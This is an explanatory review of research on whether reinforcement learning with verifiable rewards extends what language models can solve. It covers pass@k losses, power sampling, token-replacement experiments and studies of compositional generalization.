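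On Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025 together, the base model failed all 256 attempts at 265 problems and solved the other 711 at least once. After two training passes, the trained model solved 70 of the 265. After 20 passes, it solved 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711.

Many of these changes could be noise. If a model's success rate hasn't changed, a single success in 512 attempts is equally likely to fall in the first 256 or the last 256. Five successes would all fall in the last 256 only 3% of the time. Just 3 of the 38 gains at the end rested on five or more successes, while 32 of the 152 losses were problems the base model had solved at least five times. The net loss is well supported, but the claim that training made unsolvable problems solvable rests on far fewer problems, some of which the base model might have solved with more attempts.

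#### How can a group of failures give a signal?

Another run updated only on problems where all eight sampled answers failed, from which plain GRPO would have learned nothing. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

This setup instead gives a reward of +1 to a correct rollout and −1 to a wrong one, without subtracting the group's mean. Eight failures therefore produce eight negative rewards, and the update makes those answers less likely. Since probabilities must sum to 1, other answers become more likely. Suppose a wrong answer has 90% probability and the correct one 0.1%. If the update lowers the wrong answer to 80% and the others share the difference in proportion, the correct answer doubles to 0.2%. The update contains no information about which alternative is right, so most of the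 freed probability goes to other wrong answers.

A model can also fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve. If its pass@256 on a problem is 99%, all eight rollouts will still fail 87% of the time. The gain may therefore have come mainly from making rare successes more frequent.

The researchers used this idea to build a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those with four or more successes in eight attempts. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks tested, but its pass@1 was up to 2.5 points below the best alternative. They ran each method only once.

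### Rare successes that small groups miss

Zhou focuses on what he calls boundary problems, which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of single attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts. Its success rate per attempt on these problems is therefore between about 0.2% and 10%. At 0.2%, a group of eight attempts contains no success 98% of the time, which leaves the rare solutions exposed to side effects of updates from other problems.

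To test this, Zhou modified GRPO to protect such problems. The modified method samples eight answers to each problem from the base model. If all eight are wrong, training on that problem only keeps the model close to the base model. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH problems three times with each method.

| Model | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, average of three runs | 25.1% | 68.3% |
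| GRPO with protection, average of three runs | 29.0% | 73.0% |

Zhou reports that, on a separate set of 3,000 problems, protection reduced the number of lost boundary problems from 654 to 91. These counts need checking, because another table for the same study lists only 201 lost problems of all kinds under GRPO. Zhou's first GRPO run also has exactly the same scores at 1 and 256 attempts, on both Omni-MATH and MATH-500, as a run published by Yue and colleagues, although Zhou trained for 1,000 steps and they trained for 150. An independent replication would make this evidence much more convincing.

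### A theorem and the conditions it needs

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* offers a mathematical argument that gains at one attempt must come at a price. It represents a model as a mixture of strategies that all problems share. If the model uses strategy *j* with probability w_j, and that strategy solves problem *x* with probability q_xj, the chance of solving the problem is

p_x = Σ_j w_j · q_xj

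Training multiplies each w_j by exp(τ · f_j) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here f_j is strategy j's average success over all problems, and τ grows as training continues. Strategies with a high average become more common, and the others become less common.

For example, suppose strategy A always solves the first nine of ten problems and strategy B solves only the tenth. The base model uses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 82%. If training raises A to 99%, pass@1 rises to 89.2%. But the chance of solving the tenth problem within 100 attempts falls from almost 100% to 63%, so the base model is ahead at pass@100.

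If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, the theorem shows that every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. A weaker version allows a little overlap. The result can fail if each strategy is merely the best at some problem, not the only one that can solve it. Suppose two specialists always solve their own problem, solve each other's 90% of the time, and solve a third problem half the time. A generalist solves the specialists' problems 96% of the time and always solves the third. A model that uses one specialist 60% of the time and the other 40% could switch entirely to the generalist without getting worse at any of the three problems.

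A loss on some problem also doesn't guarantee a crossing. The theorem further requires that the base model's hardest problems can be solved only by strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. Training then makes those problems even harder, and the base model leads once both models have enough attempts. If a more successful strategy can also solve the hardest problems, there may be no crossing.

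The title's claim that every gain comes with a loss is therefore too broad. The work includes no new training runs, and its only comparison with real models uses Zhou's published scores for five different numbers of attempts, so it doesn't show that language models meet these conditions. A more basic limitation is that the theorem keeps q_xj fixed, which means training can change how often the model uses a strategy but can't improve the strategy or create a new one. The conclusion that reinforcement learning can't extend what a model solves follows largely from this assumption. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, practice on single operations made long chains of them more reliable, which is the kind of improvement the theorem leaves out.

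### Where the explanations agree and conflict

In all four analyses, average performance can rise while a minority of problems become harder, and the losses that matter when the model gets many attempts involve rare correct answers. All four also depend on training on one problem affecting others. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, if each problem had its own separate weights and training followed the exact gradient, no success rate would ever fall and the curves could not cross.

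Researchers usually measure the losses on problems outside the training set. Yang excluded DeepScaleR's training problems from the competition set and still found locked problems in it. Those problems never appeared in training, so a small group can't have missed their rare solutions, and the model can't have been overtrained on them. Zhou's explanation and the overtraining explanation describe what happens to training problems, so both still need to explain how the damage spreads to other problems. The theorem includes shared strategies, but nobody has yet identified the strategies that DeepScaleR or ProRL lost.

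Zhou and Yang disagree about which problems get worse results. In Zhou's simplified model, the language model improves on every problem that starts above a certain success rate and fails every problem that starts below it. The two AIME problems started at the same measured rate, but one improved and the other got worse, which no such threshold can explain. Shared strategies could explain the difference if the two problems depended on different ones.

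Larger groups should help if missed successes are the main cause. On a problem the model solves 1% of the time, increasing the group from 4 rollouts to 16 raises the chance of at least one success from 4% to 15%. Yet Yang's model trained with groups of 16 was no closer to the base model at 4,096 attempts than the one trained with groups of 4. But the differences were within the noise, and 16 is small compared with the 512 rollouts that helped ProRL recover.

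The proposed remedies are almost opposites. Zhou stops ordinary training on problems with no success in eight attempts, while *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* recommends concentrating on them. Both report better pass@256 than the base model. The results are compatible because the reward schemes differ. When all eight attempts fail, GRPO gets no training signal, whereas the +1 and −1 scheme suppresses all eight wrong answers. A direct test would apply both remedies to the same base model and the same set of problems, with the set large enough to detect a difference of one or two points.

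## How much of the gain can be recovered without training the base model?

If reinforcement learning only selects among behaviours the base model already has, a better way of sampling from the base model should give the same results without changing its weights. The pass@k comparisons allowed the base model hundreds of attempts per problem, but a stricter test allows only one answer.

### Power sampling

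Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start from the idea that training sharpens the base model's distribution, and they try to sharpen it directly. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each complete answer *y* with probability

π(y) = P(y | x)^α / Z

where P is the base model's probability and Z makes the results sum to 1. They use α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Nothing in the method checks whether an answer is correct.

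Low temperature also sharpens the model's distribution, but it treats each token separately, while the power distribution takes account of everything that could follow. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, a model can begin its answer in one of two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same text. The second has a probability of 60% and leads to four different texts, each with a probability of 15%. With α = 2, the first opening gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second gets 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, so the first opening's probability rises to 64%. At the matching low temperature (τ = 1/2), the weights are 0.4² and 0.6², so its probability falls to 31%. The power distribution therefore gives less weight than low temperature does to openings that are likely but split their probability among many continuations.

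Exact sampling would require a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a change to a sample and then accepts or rejects it:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program accepts the new version with probability min(1, [P(new)^α · q(old)] / [P(old)^α · q(new)]). Here q(new) is the chance that rewriting the old version would produce the new one, and q(old) is the reverse.
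4. After ten proposed rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

On MATH-500, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The next table gives the single-answer scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The GRPO version was trained only on mathematics.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
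| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500, but low temperature alone recovers 67%. The most striking result in the original experiments was power sampling's 59.8-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini. That lead mostly reflects a poor GRPO training run, which raised the model's MATH-500 score by only 0.6 points and lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

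Other researchers have made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling. But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the samplers never reach the power distribution they target with a realistic amount of computation. A much simpler procedure, which periodically keeps the most likely partial answers and copies them, reproduced most of the gains. When Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely, the improvement over low-temperature sampling was noisy and depended on the model and task.

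They also show that the power distribution is what KL-penalised reinforcement learning would produce at its optimum if the reward for an answer were

R(y) = β(α − 1) · log P(y | x)

Power sampling relies on the likelihood the base model assigns to an answer instead of checking whether the answer is correct. If it falls short of reinforcement learning, the reason may be that likelihood is a poor guide to correctness, and the base model could still contain the correct answers.

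### Harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared several explanations of the gain on one pair of models, Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. Their main test was the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised the single-attempt success rate from 10.00% to 19.32%.

On MATH-500, power sampling added 2.4 points for this base model, 2.6 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.5 for Llama-3.2-3B, or 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME it gave no consistent gain. Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 10.0% to 9.6% on the 2024 problems and rose from 9.6% to 13.8% on the 2025 problems, but always choosing the most likely token gave 13.3% on the 2025 problems. Qwen3-8B-Base did slightly worse with power sampling on both sets.

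These gains look much smaller than the original 25 points, partly because Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already captures some of the benefit of sharpening. In the original experiments, power sampling beat low-temperature sampling by only 3 to 8 points on MATH-500.

Length was probably another problem. The test used a longer limit but kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block. Each block was therefore presumably about 512 tokens instead of 192, which gave the sampler fewer chances to revise each part. The share of AIME answers without a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a sampler that favours likely text may favour it too. The AIME result is therefore good evidence against this sampler on long problems, but weaker evidence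 against sharpening in general.

### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the base model's tokens with the trained model's. At each step, both models receive the same text. The program samples from the base model as usual unless the two models' most likely next tokens differ, in which case it inserts the trained model's token. These replacements occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

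| Change to the base model's output | Success at one attempt on AIME | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Begin with "Alright"; use the base model's likeliest token where the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's token where the models disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48% | −59% |
| (Trained model, for comparison) | 19.32% | 100% |

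The base and trained models prefer the same token at 96% of positions, and the informative finding is that they disagree so rarely. The procedure can't show that the base model contributed 96% of the result. If the program always took the most likely token instead of sampling, its output would be identical to the trained model's, however often the two models disagreed.

The trained model also decides where to intervene and what to write there. A weak chess player who receives a grandmaster's move at two critical moments may win, but that doesn't show the player could have won alone. An intervention can test what the base model can do by itself only if it needs no help from the trained model while the answer is being written.

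Replacing four per cent of the tokens is also a bigger change than it sounds. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 replacements, and every replacement influenced what the base model wrote next. The base model's own answers averaged only 3,248 tokens. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

### "Alright", "Okay" and "Wait"

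The first replacement was always "Alright", because the trained model almost always began with that word. Forcing the base model to begin with it, and changing nothing else, recovered 35% of the gain. This figure is rough, because the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and the longer opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from a fixed opening in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. When they began every Olmo-3-7B answer with the same two tokens, a full stop with a blank line and then "Okay", the model's MATH-500 score rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Beginning with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version. They chose the opening without using correct answers,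 by trying 20 likely openings on 30 problems and picking the one that led to the most consistent answers across repeated attempts.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues traced the effect to the data. In a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated this stage of training. The model then scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when its answers began with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% without the replacement and 38.3% for "Okay". The opening apparently brings out a style of reasoning the model learned from those examples. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of Olmo's effective opening from 0.14 to 0.65, which is a clear case of selection on standing variation.

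The gap between these results and the 35% on AIME could come from differences in the models, prompts and token limits, but differences in the training runs may matter most. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that their trained models differed from the base models mainly in the first two tokens. If training mostly changes how a model begins its answer, later tokens account for little of the gain.

In the AIME experiment, later tokens mattered more. After the same "Alright", the trained model's choices added another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6). Zhang and colleagues tested whether simple rules could reproduce this gain. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, so one rule inserted "Wait" whenever the base model started a new section straight after a formula. Accuracy fell to 4.48%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base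 model's five most likely tokens, which gave 6.25%. Forcing "Wait" and also opening with "Alright" gave 0.26%.

Copying the trained model's most visible habit at the wrong time therefore did harm. These rules were crude, and a learned rule might do better. But their failure fits the earlier finding that self-reflective phrases don't by themselves make answers more accurate.

### Why the shares don't add up

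The opening's 35% and the later tokens' 56% add up to the 90.5% (after rounding) only because Zhang and colleagues measured the later tokens' share with the opening already in place. Suppose a base model scores 10%, a good opening alone raises this to 13%, good later choices alone raise it to 12%, and both together raise it to 18%. The later choices then add 2 points without the opening and 5 points with it. They have no single share of the gain, because part of it requires both. Zhang and colleagues did not test the later replacements without "Alright", so the 56% applies only to answers that begin that way.

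Different interventions can also recover the same part of the gain. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling recovers 18% of the gain and token replacement recovers 107%, which add up to 125%. Each percentage measures how much of the gap one intervention can close, but we can't use these percentages to work out how much of the gain each cause contributed.

### More problems solved in 256 attempts

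With 256 attempts per AIME problem, the combination that borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. One would not have predicted this from the trained model's own scores. The combination led the trained model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was almost as large, but the interval, from −0.3 to 10.7, includes zero.

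Having two models alone did not produce this result. Zhang and colleagues also had the trained model generate 92% of the answers in full and the base model generate the rest. Accuracy was the same at one attempt but only 61.45% at 256. The pattern was similar for Qwen3-8B, where the combination scored 72.5%, the trained model 66.8% and the base model 68.3%.

The combination kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. It averaged 8.8 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model and 9.4 for the base model. More varied answers also mean more lucky guesses on AIME, but the base model had the most varied answers and did not score highest. Each method got the same number of attempts but not the same amount of compute, because the combination runs both models for every token.

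Even when a trained model solves fewer problems than the base model given many attempts, its individual choices may still be useful on problems it no longer solves itself. The result does not show whether the base model could have found those solutions alone.

### Do models learn when to reason?

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) gave the trained model a smaller role. They first used its internal activity to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning when added to its internal activity. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model selected the category, but the base model still produced the words.

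For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering about 5% to 12% of tokens recovered an average of 76% of the gain on three mathematics benchmarks. For four distilled models, steering recovered only 11%. The difference persisted between two 32-billion-parameter models with nearly equal gains on MATH-500, where steering recovered 60% for the one trained by reinforcement learning and 15% for the distilled one. These results agree with earlier evidence that distillation adds abilities the base model lacks, although Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may simply capture distilled models less well.

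Recovery also differed between small and large models. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, it was only 49% to 60% on the two harder benchmarks, compared with the 76% average. Larger gains on harder problems may therefore involve more than a handful of existing habits.

This is better evidence than token replacement that the base model has the necessary abilities, because the trained model could not choose the words. But the trained model still determined when the vectors were applied, and Venhoff and colleagues had fitted the vectors to its next tokens. In their controls, choosing categories at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the trained model had also learned which kind of step to take.

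### Sparse selection from 50 problems

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They argue that reinforcement learning is "sparse policy selection" and that a method using much less compute can replace it. In four pairs of models, the trained model's top token differed from the base model's at 1% to 4% of positions. The new token was usually the base model's second most likely, and the base model was much less certain at these positions than elsewhere. They state that the new token was always among the base model's top five, but their own counts show exceptions at up to 0.12% of positions.

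The paper's causal test replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and recovered the trained model's accuracy exactly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test always took the likeliest token and so had to reproduce the trained model's answer.

ReasonMaxxer, the proposed replacement, trains only a small add-on with less than 1% as many weights as the model. The base model writes 20 answers to each of 150 problems, and the method keeps 50 problems that have both right and wrong answers. It then makes one training pass through these 1,000 answers. Where the model is uncertain about the next token, the method raises the probability of tokens from correct answers and lowers that of tokens from wrong ones. Everywhere else, it keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

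ReasonMaxxer cost $4 to $25 per model. Akgül and colleagues put the cost of the reinforcement-learning runs they compared it with at $42 to $103,000, though many of these figures are estimates. ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two models trained by reinforcement learning averaged 41.0% and 48.5%.

The comparison at 32 billion parameters is doubtful. Akgül and colleagues measured Open-Reasoner-Zero, the $103,000 model, at 64.6% on MATH-500, just above ReasonMaxxer's 63.6%. Venhoff and colleagues measured the same public model at 95.8%. Prompts and grading differed, but the 31-point gap suggests that the first evaluation substantially understated the model's ability.

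ReasonMaxxer also changes the model's weights, using the model's own answers and checking whether each is correct. It calculates the advantage with the same formula as GRPO, but it doesn't have the changed model write new answers and learn from those too. Its success suggests that, for these models and benchmarks, much of the gain can be obtained from the base model's first set of answers. It doesn't show that the reward was unnecessary. Learning from correct answers alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.8% to only 39.8% on MATH-500, compared with 50.2% when the method also used the wrong ones.

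### Little learned, or a few decisions that matter?

If training changes only a few tokens, it may have taught the model little, or those few tokens may largely determine whether the model succeeds. The count alone can't distinguish these cases, because success rates multiply across steps. If a solution depends on ten one-token decisions, training that raises the chance of getting each one right from 30% to 90% affects only ten tokens but raises the success rate from about one in 170,000 to 35%.

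ReasonMaxxer's low cost and the two-token openings that matched full training on MATH-500 are the best evidence that there was little to learn. On AIME, the evidence suggests that a few decisions matter. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty predicts well where the base and trained models will differ most. But knowing where to intervene was not enough. Using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement raised the score with the "Alright" opening by 1.5 points, while using the trained model's token raised it by 5.2. Power sampling may fail for a similar reason. According to Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, the power distribution also differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain points, but power sampling chooses there by likelihood, without information about which choice leads to a correct answer.

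Both readings are compatible with standing variation if we distinguish tokens from whole solutions. Nearly every token that training promoted was already a common variant in the base model, but a particular combination of those tokens may have been far too rare for the model to produce in any realistic number of attempts.

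## Can training produce behaviour that the base model never samples?

In 1896, breeders in Illinois began to select maize for the protein and oil in its grain. From a single population, they bred separate lines for high and low values of each, without bringing in maize from elsewhere. Grain in the starting population contained 8–12% protein and 4–6% oil. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* (Bodnar, Schroder and Scott, 2016) reports that after 100 generations the protein lines had reached 32% and 4%, and the oil lines 20% and 1%. All four values are far outside the starting ranges.

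Traits of this kind usually depend on many genes, each with a small effect. For human height, almost 50 known genetic regions together explained only about 5% of the genetic variation (Hill, 2010, *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*). Suppose that 50 independent genes affect the protein in maize, and that the version of each gene that raises protein has a frequency of 50%. An egg or pollen cell then carries 25 of these versions on average, and only about one in 475 million carries 45 or more. If selection raises every frequency to 90%, the average cell carries 45, so a combination that was practically absent becomes typical, even though all the versions in it were common from the start.

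The maize lines show how far selection can carry a population beyond its starting range, but new mutations arose during those 100 generations and may account for some of the later gains. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from variants already present in 1896. Hill describes an analysis of selection experiments that compared the response after 50 generations with the response in the first generation. A model with a realistic spread of gene effects fitted the data well, but a model with mutation and infinitely many tiny effects fitted almost as well.

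A long solution is also a combination of steps. If a base model gets each of eight independent steps right 30% of the time, it completes all eight about once in 15,000 tries, and has a 1.7% chance of doing so at least once in 256 tries. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model completes all eight 43% of the time.

Maize plants combine gene versions by mating, while a language model samples a new combination of steps each time it writes an answer. The arithmetic holds only if the model performs each step as well in the middle of a long solution as it does in isolation, and also chooses the right next step. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how far training develops these two abilities.

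### Practising single steps

The algebra experiment by Wang and colleagues, which rewarded only single operations, comes closest to the eight-step example. They looked at the two- to five-step problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training, the model had a success rate of at least one in eight on 22.6% of these problems, and its average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

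A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%, which on a five-step problem means getting each step right 47% of the time. So the models may have been fairly competent at the individual steps of some problems they seemed unable to solve. The main experiments also didn't compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, so they don't show that reinforcement learning was necessary to improve the steps.

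In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found much less transfer from single steps to longer problems. Their problems used data structures, such as lists and search trees. A model might have to insert 4 into a list at position 2, or carry out several insertions and deletions and give the final list. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on either single operations or sequences, for the same number of training steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems up to 30.

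Training on single insertions gave only a small gain on sequences of insertions. When the sequences mixed insertions and deletions, training on single operations gave little or no gain, and two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern. The hardest task required working along separate branches and then merging the results. The starting model was already almost perfect at the individual operations in this task, but after training on single operations, its performance on the full task still fell quickly to nearly zero as the problems grew. Training on sequences worked much better for every kind of sequence, and it usually improved single operations as well.

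He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using worked solutions that a program had generated from templates. The fine-tuned model did well on problems of the lengths used in training but much worse on longer ones. The model trained by reinforcement learning held up better.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar gap in mathematics. Training on two separate skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models rarely solved problems that needed both.

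Multiplying success rates can't fully explain these failures. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time should complete 30 independent steps 74% of the time, so nearly perfect single steps should have produced reasonable results on the longer problems. He and colleagues suggest that early errors spoil everything after them, and that long problems lead to intermediate states that single-step practice never covers. Switching between operations is another difficulty. In the algebra experiment, every operation takes two elements of the same system and returns a third, so the result of one step can be used directly in the next. That may explain why single-step practice transferred better there, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

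### Practising short combinations

If practising the parts is not enough, researchers can reward a model for short combinations and test it on longer ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 functions that change text. One removes repeated letters, and another puts marks around every letter. The functions have names such as func_16 that don't indicate what they do.

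Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions by imitating its own correct answers, a method called rejection fine-tuning. It saw each function's definition when writing these answers, but the fine-tuning examples left the definitions out, so the model had to remember them. This fine-tuned model is the base model in the comparison. In the next stage, the model saw only the function names, and it was tested on functions that had not appeared in that stage's training problems.

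| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two nested functions | Accuracy with three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| GRPO on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

GRPO on pairs also raised accuracy on problems with four nested functions from about 1% to about 15%. With five functions, a model trained on a mixture of pairs and single functions had a lead over the base model that grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, its lead shrank as attempts increased, as in the studies where base models caught up. Yuan and colleagues argue that those studies used problems on which the base model already did well with many attempts, so training provided little incentive to develop a new skill.

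The base model already solved some pairs of functions, so GRPO had correct rollouts to reward. Its accuracy with three functions is uncertain, because Yuan and colleagues describe it both as near zero and as 5%.

The first stage of fine-tuning may have created part of the problem that the second stage solved. More than half of the base model's answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, for example by analysing only one function, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. After GRPO on pairs, the model never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was applying an individual function wrongly. All the fine-tuning examples had contained a single function, so the model may have learned to treat every problem as a single function. In that case, GRPO partly restored an ability that the original Llama already had. Testing the original Llama on nested functions,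 with the definitions in the prompt, would help to show whether the skill was new or recovered.

The supervised control, rejection fine-tuning, also has limits. It learns only from correct answers, and in this experiment it collected new answers only between rounds, while GRPO also learned from wrong answers and sampled new answers throughout. The comparison is therefore good evidence against this form of imitation, but it provides little evidence about imitation of expert solutions.

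The skill did transfer to another task. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basic steps of both the text functions and Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number. The model solved 17% of Countdown puzzles with three numbers. GRPO on single text functions raised this to about 20%, while GRPO that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. Neither run included Countdown puzzles. A model without the Countdown fine-tuning failed completely. The transferred skill may have been a general habit of working through all the parts of a problem in order, which helps only a model that can do the parts.

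Related evidence comes from tasks not built around invented functions. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree, with a branch for each part of the calculation. Reinforcement learning helped models with larger puzzles and with tree shapes they had not seen in training. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and they still struggled when most of the calculation was on the right-hand side of the tree. Trees with the same number of operations can differ in difficulty, so the number of steps alone doesn't predict success.

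*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. With reinforcement learning on the original problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 40.3% of chains of three problems; adding the pairs raised this to 69.4%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.4%. These are large gains on ordinary problems, but the models could clearly combine solutions already, since they solved about half the chains without training on pairs, and the added training made them more reliable at it.

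In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to text functions to study what the training should contain. They distinguish skills, such as applying a function, from routing, which is choosing which earlier result the next step should use. Training used combinations of three steps, and the tests included combinations of four. Reinforcement learning on whole combinations gave the same accuracy on single functions as teaching the functions directly, and it also helped with new combinations. When they left a skill or routing pattern out of the reinforcement learning, practising it in isolation later did not make up for the omission, but practising combinations that used it did. This agrees with the data-structure experiments, where sequences were also the better training material.

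### How much does the model need to start with?

Kong and colleagues' analysis also shows why reinforcement learning needs some examples of a combination before it can make that combination more common. Let E be a choice that a model sometimes makes, such as using an earlier result in a later step. Let P(E) be the share of rollouts that contain it, and let Δ be the success rate with the choice minus the success rate without it. By Bayes' rule, the share of E among successful rollouts exceeds its share among all rollouts by

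P(E) · (1 − P(E)) · Δ / P(success)

Suppose the choice appears in 1% of rollouts, and rollouts succeed 50% of the time with it and 5% without it. The choice then appears in about 9% of successful rollouts. If the choice never appears, P(E) and the excess are both zero, however useful it would be.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a case that fits this analysis. The problems chained together calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), and the model was trained by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations. This training substantially improved performance on those chains if the earlier supervised examples had included chains of two. It gave no improvement if they had included no chains, even though the model could do the individual calculations.

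*Select and Improve* presents this result as in tension with the text-function experiment, where no supervised example contained a pair. A likely reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues rewarded pairs, which their model could already solve occasionally. In the finite-field experiment, the rewards began at chains of three to five, where a model that had never seen a chain may have had almost no successes to learn from.

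Starting with problems that were too hard had the same effect in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which used text problems with four nested functions. With direct reinforcement learning, accuracy stayed below 3% after up to 80 million training tokens. A supervised warm-up on combinations of functions raised accuracy to about 40% when the problems drew on all 21 functions, and about 48% when they used only the 11 that leave the text's length unchanged. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to about 50% and 61%, using half as many tokens in total as the longest direct run. The scores are averages over three runs on 512 new problems. Supervised training produced most of the gain, which shows that the poor result for rejection fine-tuning does not apply to supervised training in general.

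Ma and Anand (2026) make a stronger claim in a workshop presentation, *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They claim that supervised fine-tuning creates the ability to combine operations, and that reinforcement learning maintains this ability but can't extend it to greater depth. They tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on writing programs from a fixed set of operations. A handful of supervised examples that allowed no shortcut was enough to create the ability, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. The claim about depth conflicts with *Select and Improve*, where reinforcement learning extended two-part examples to longer chains, so whether it holds probably depends on the task or the training recipe.

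Pretraining data can also contain examples that happen to prepare a model for a later task. To control for this, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained models on data the researchers chose for every stage. The models could apply their reasoning in an unusual context only if pretraining had included some of that context, though a small amount was enough. With the same total computation, mid-training (a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning) followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on hard problems unlike those in training.

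The exposure needed can therefore be small, but the threshold will vary between runs, because a run that draws more rollouts can pick up rarer combinations.

### What happens when every rollout fails?

Plain GRPO learns nothing from a group of failures, but on programming problems designers can often avoid this by giving partial credit for each test a program passes. Suppose eight programs pass 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 of ten tests. With partial credit, the best program has an advantage of +2.1 and those that pass no tests have −1.0, so the update favours programs that pass more tests, even though none passes all ten.

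*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used partial credit to train a model to solve programming problems that it previously could not. The full success rate still stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, and then accuracy rose steeply. "Grokking" refers to this kind of sudden improvement after a long period with almost none.

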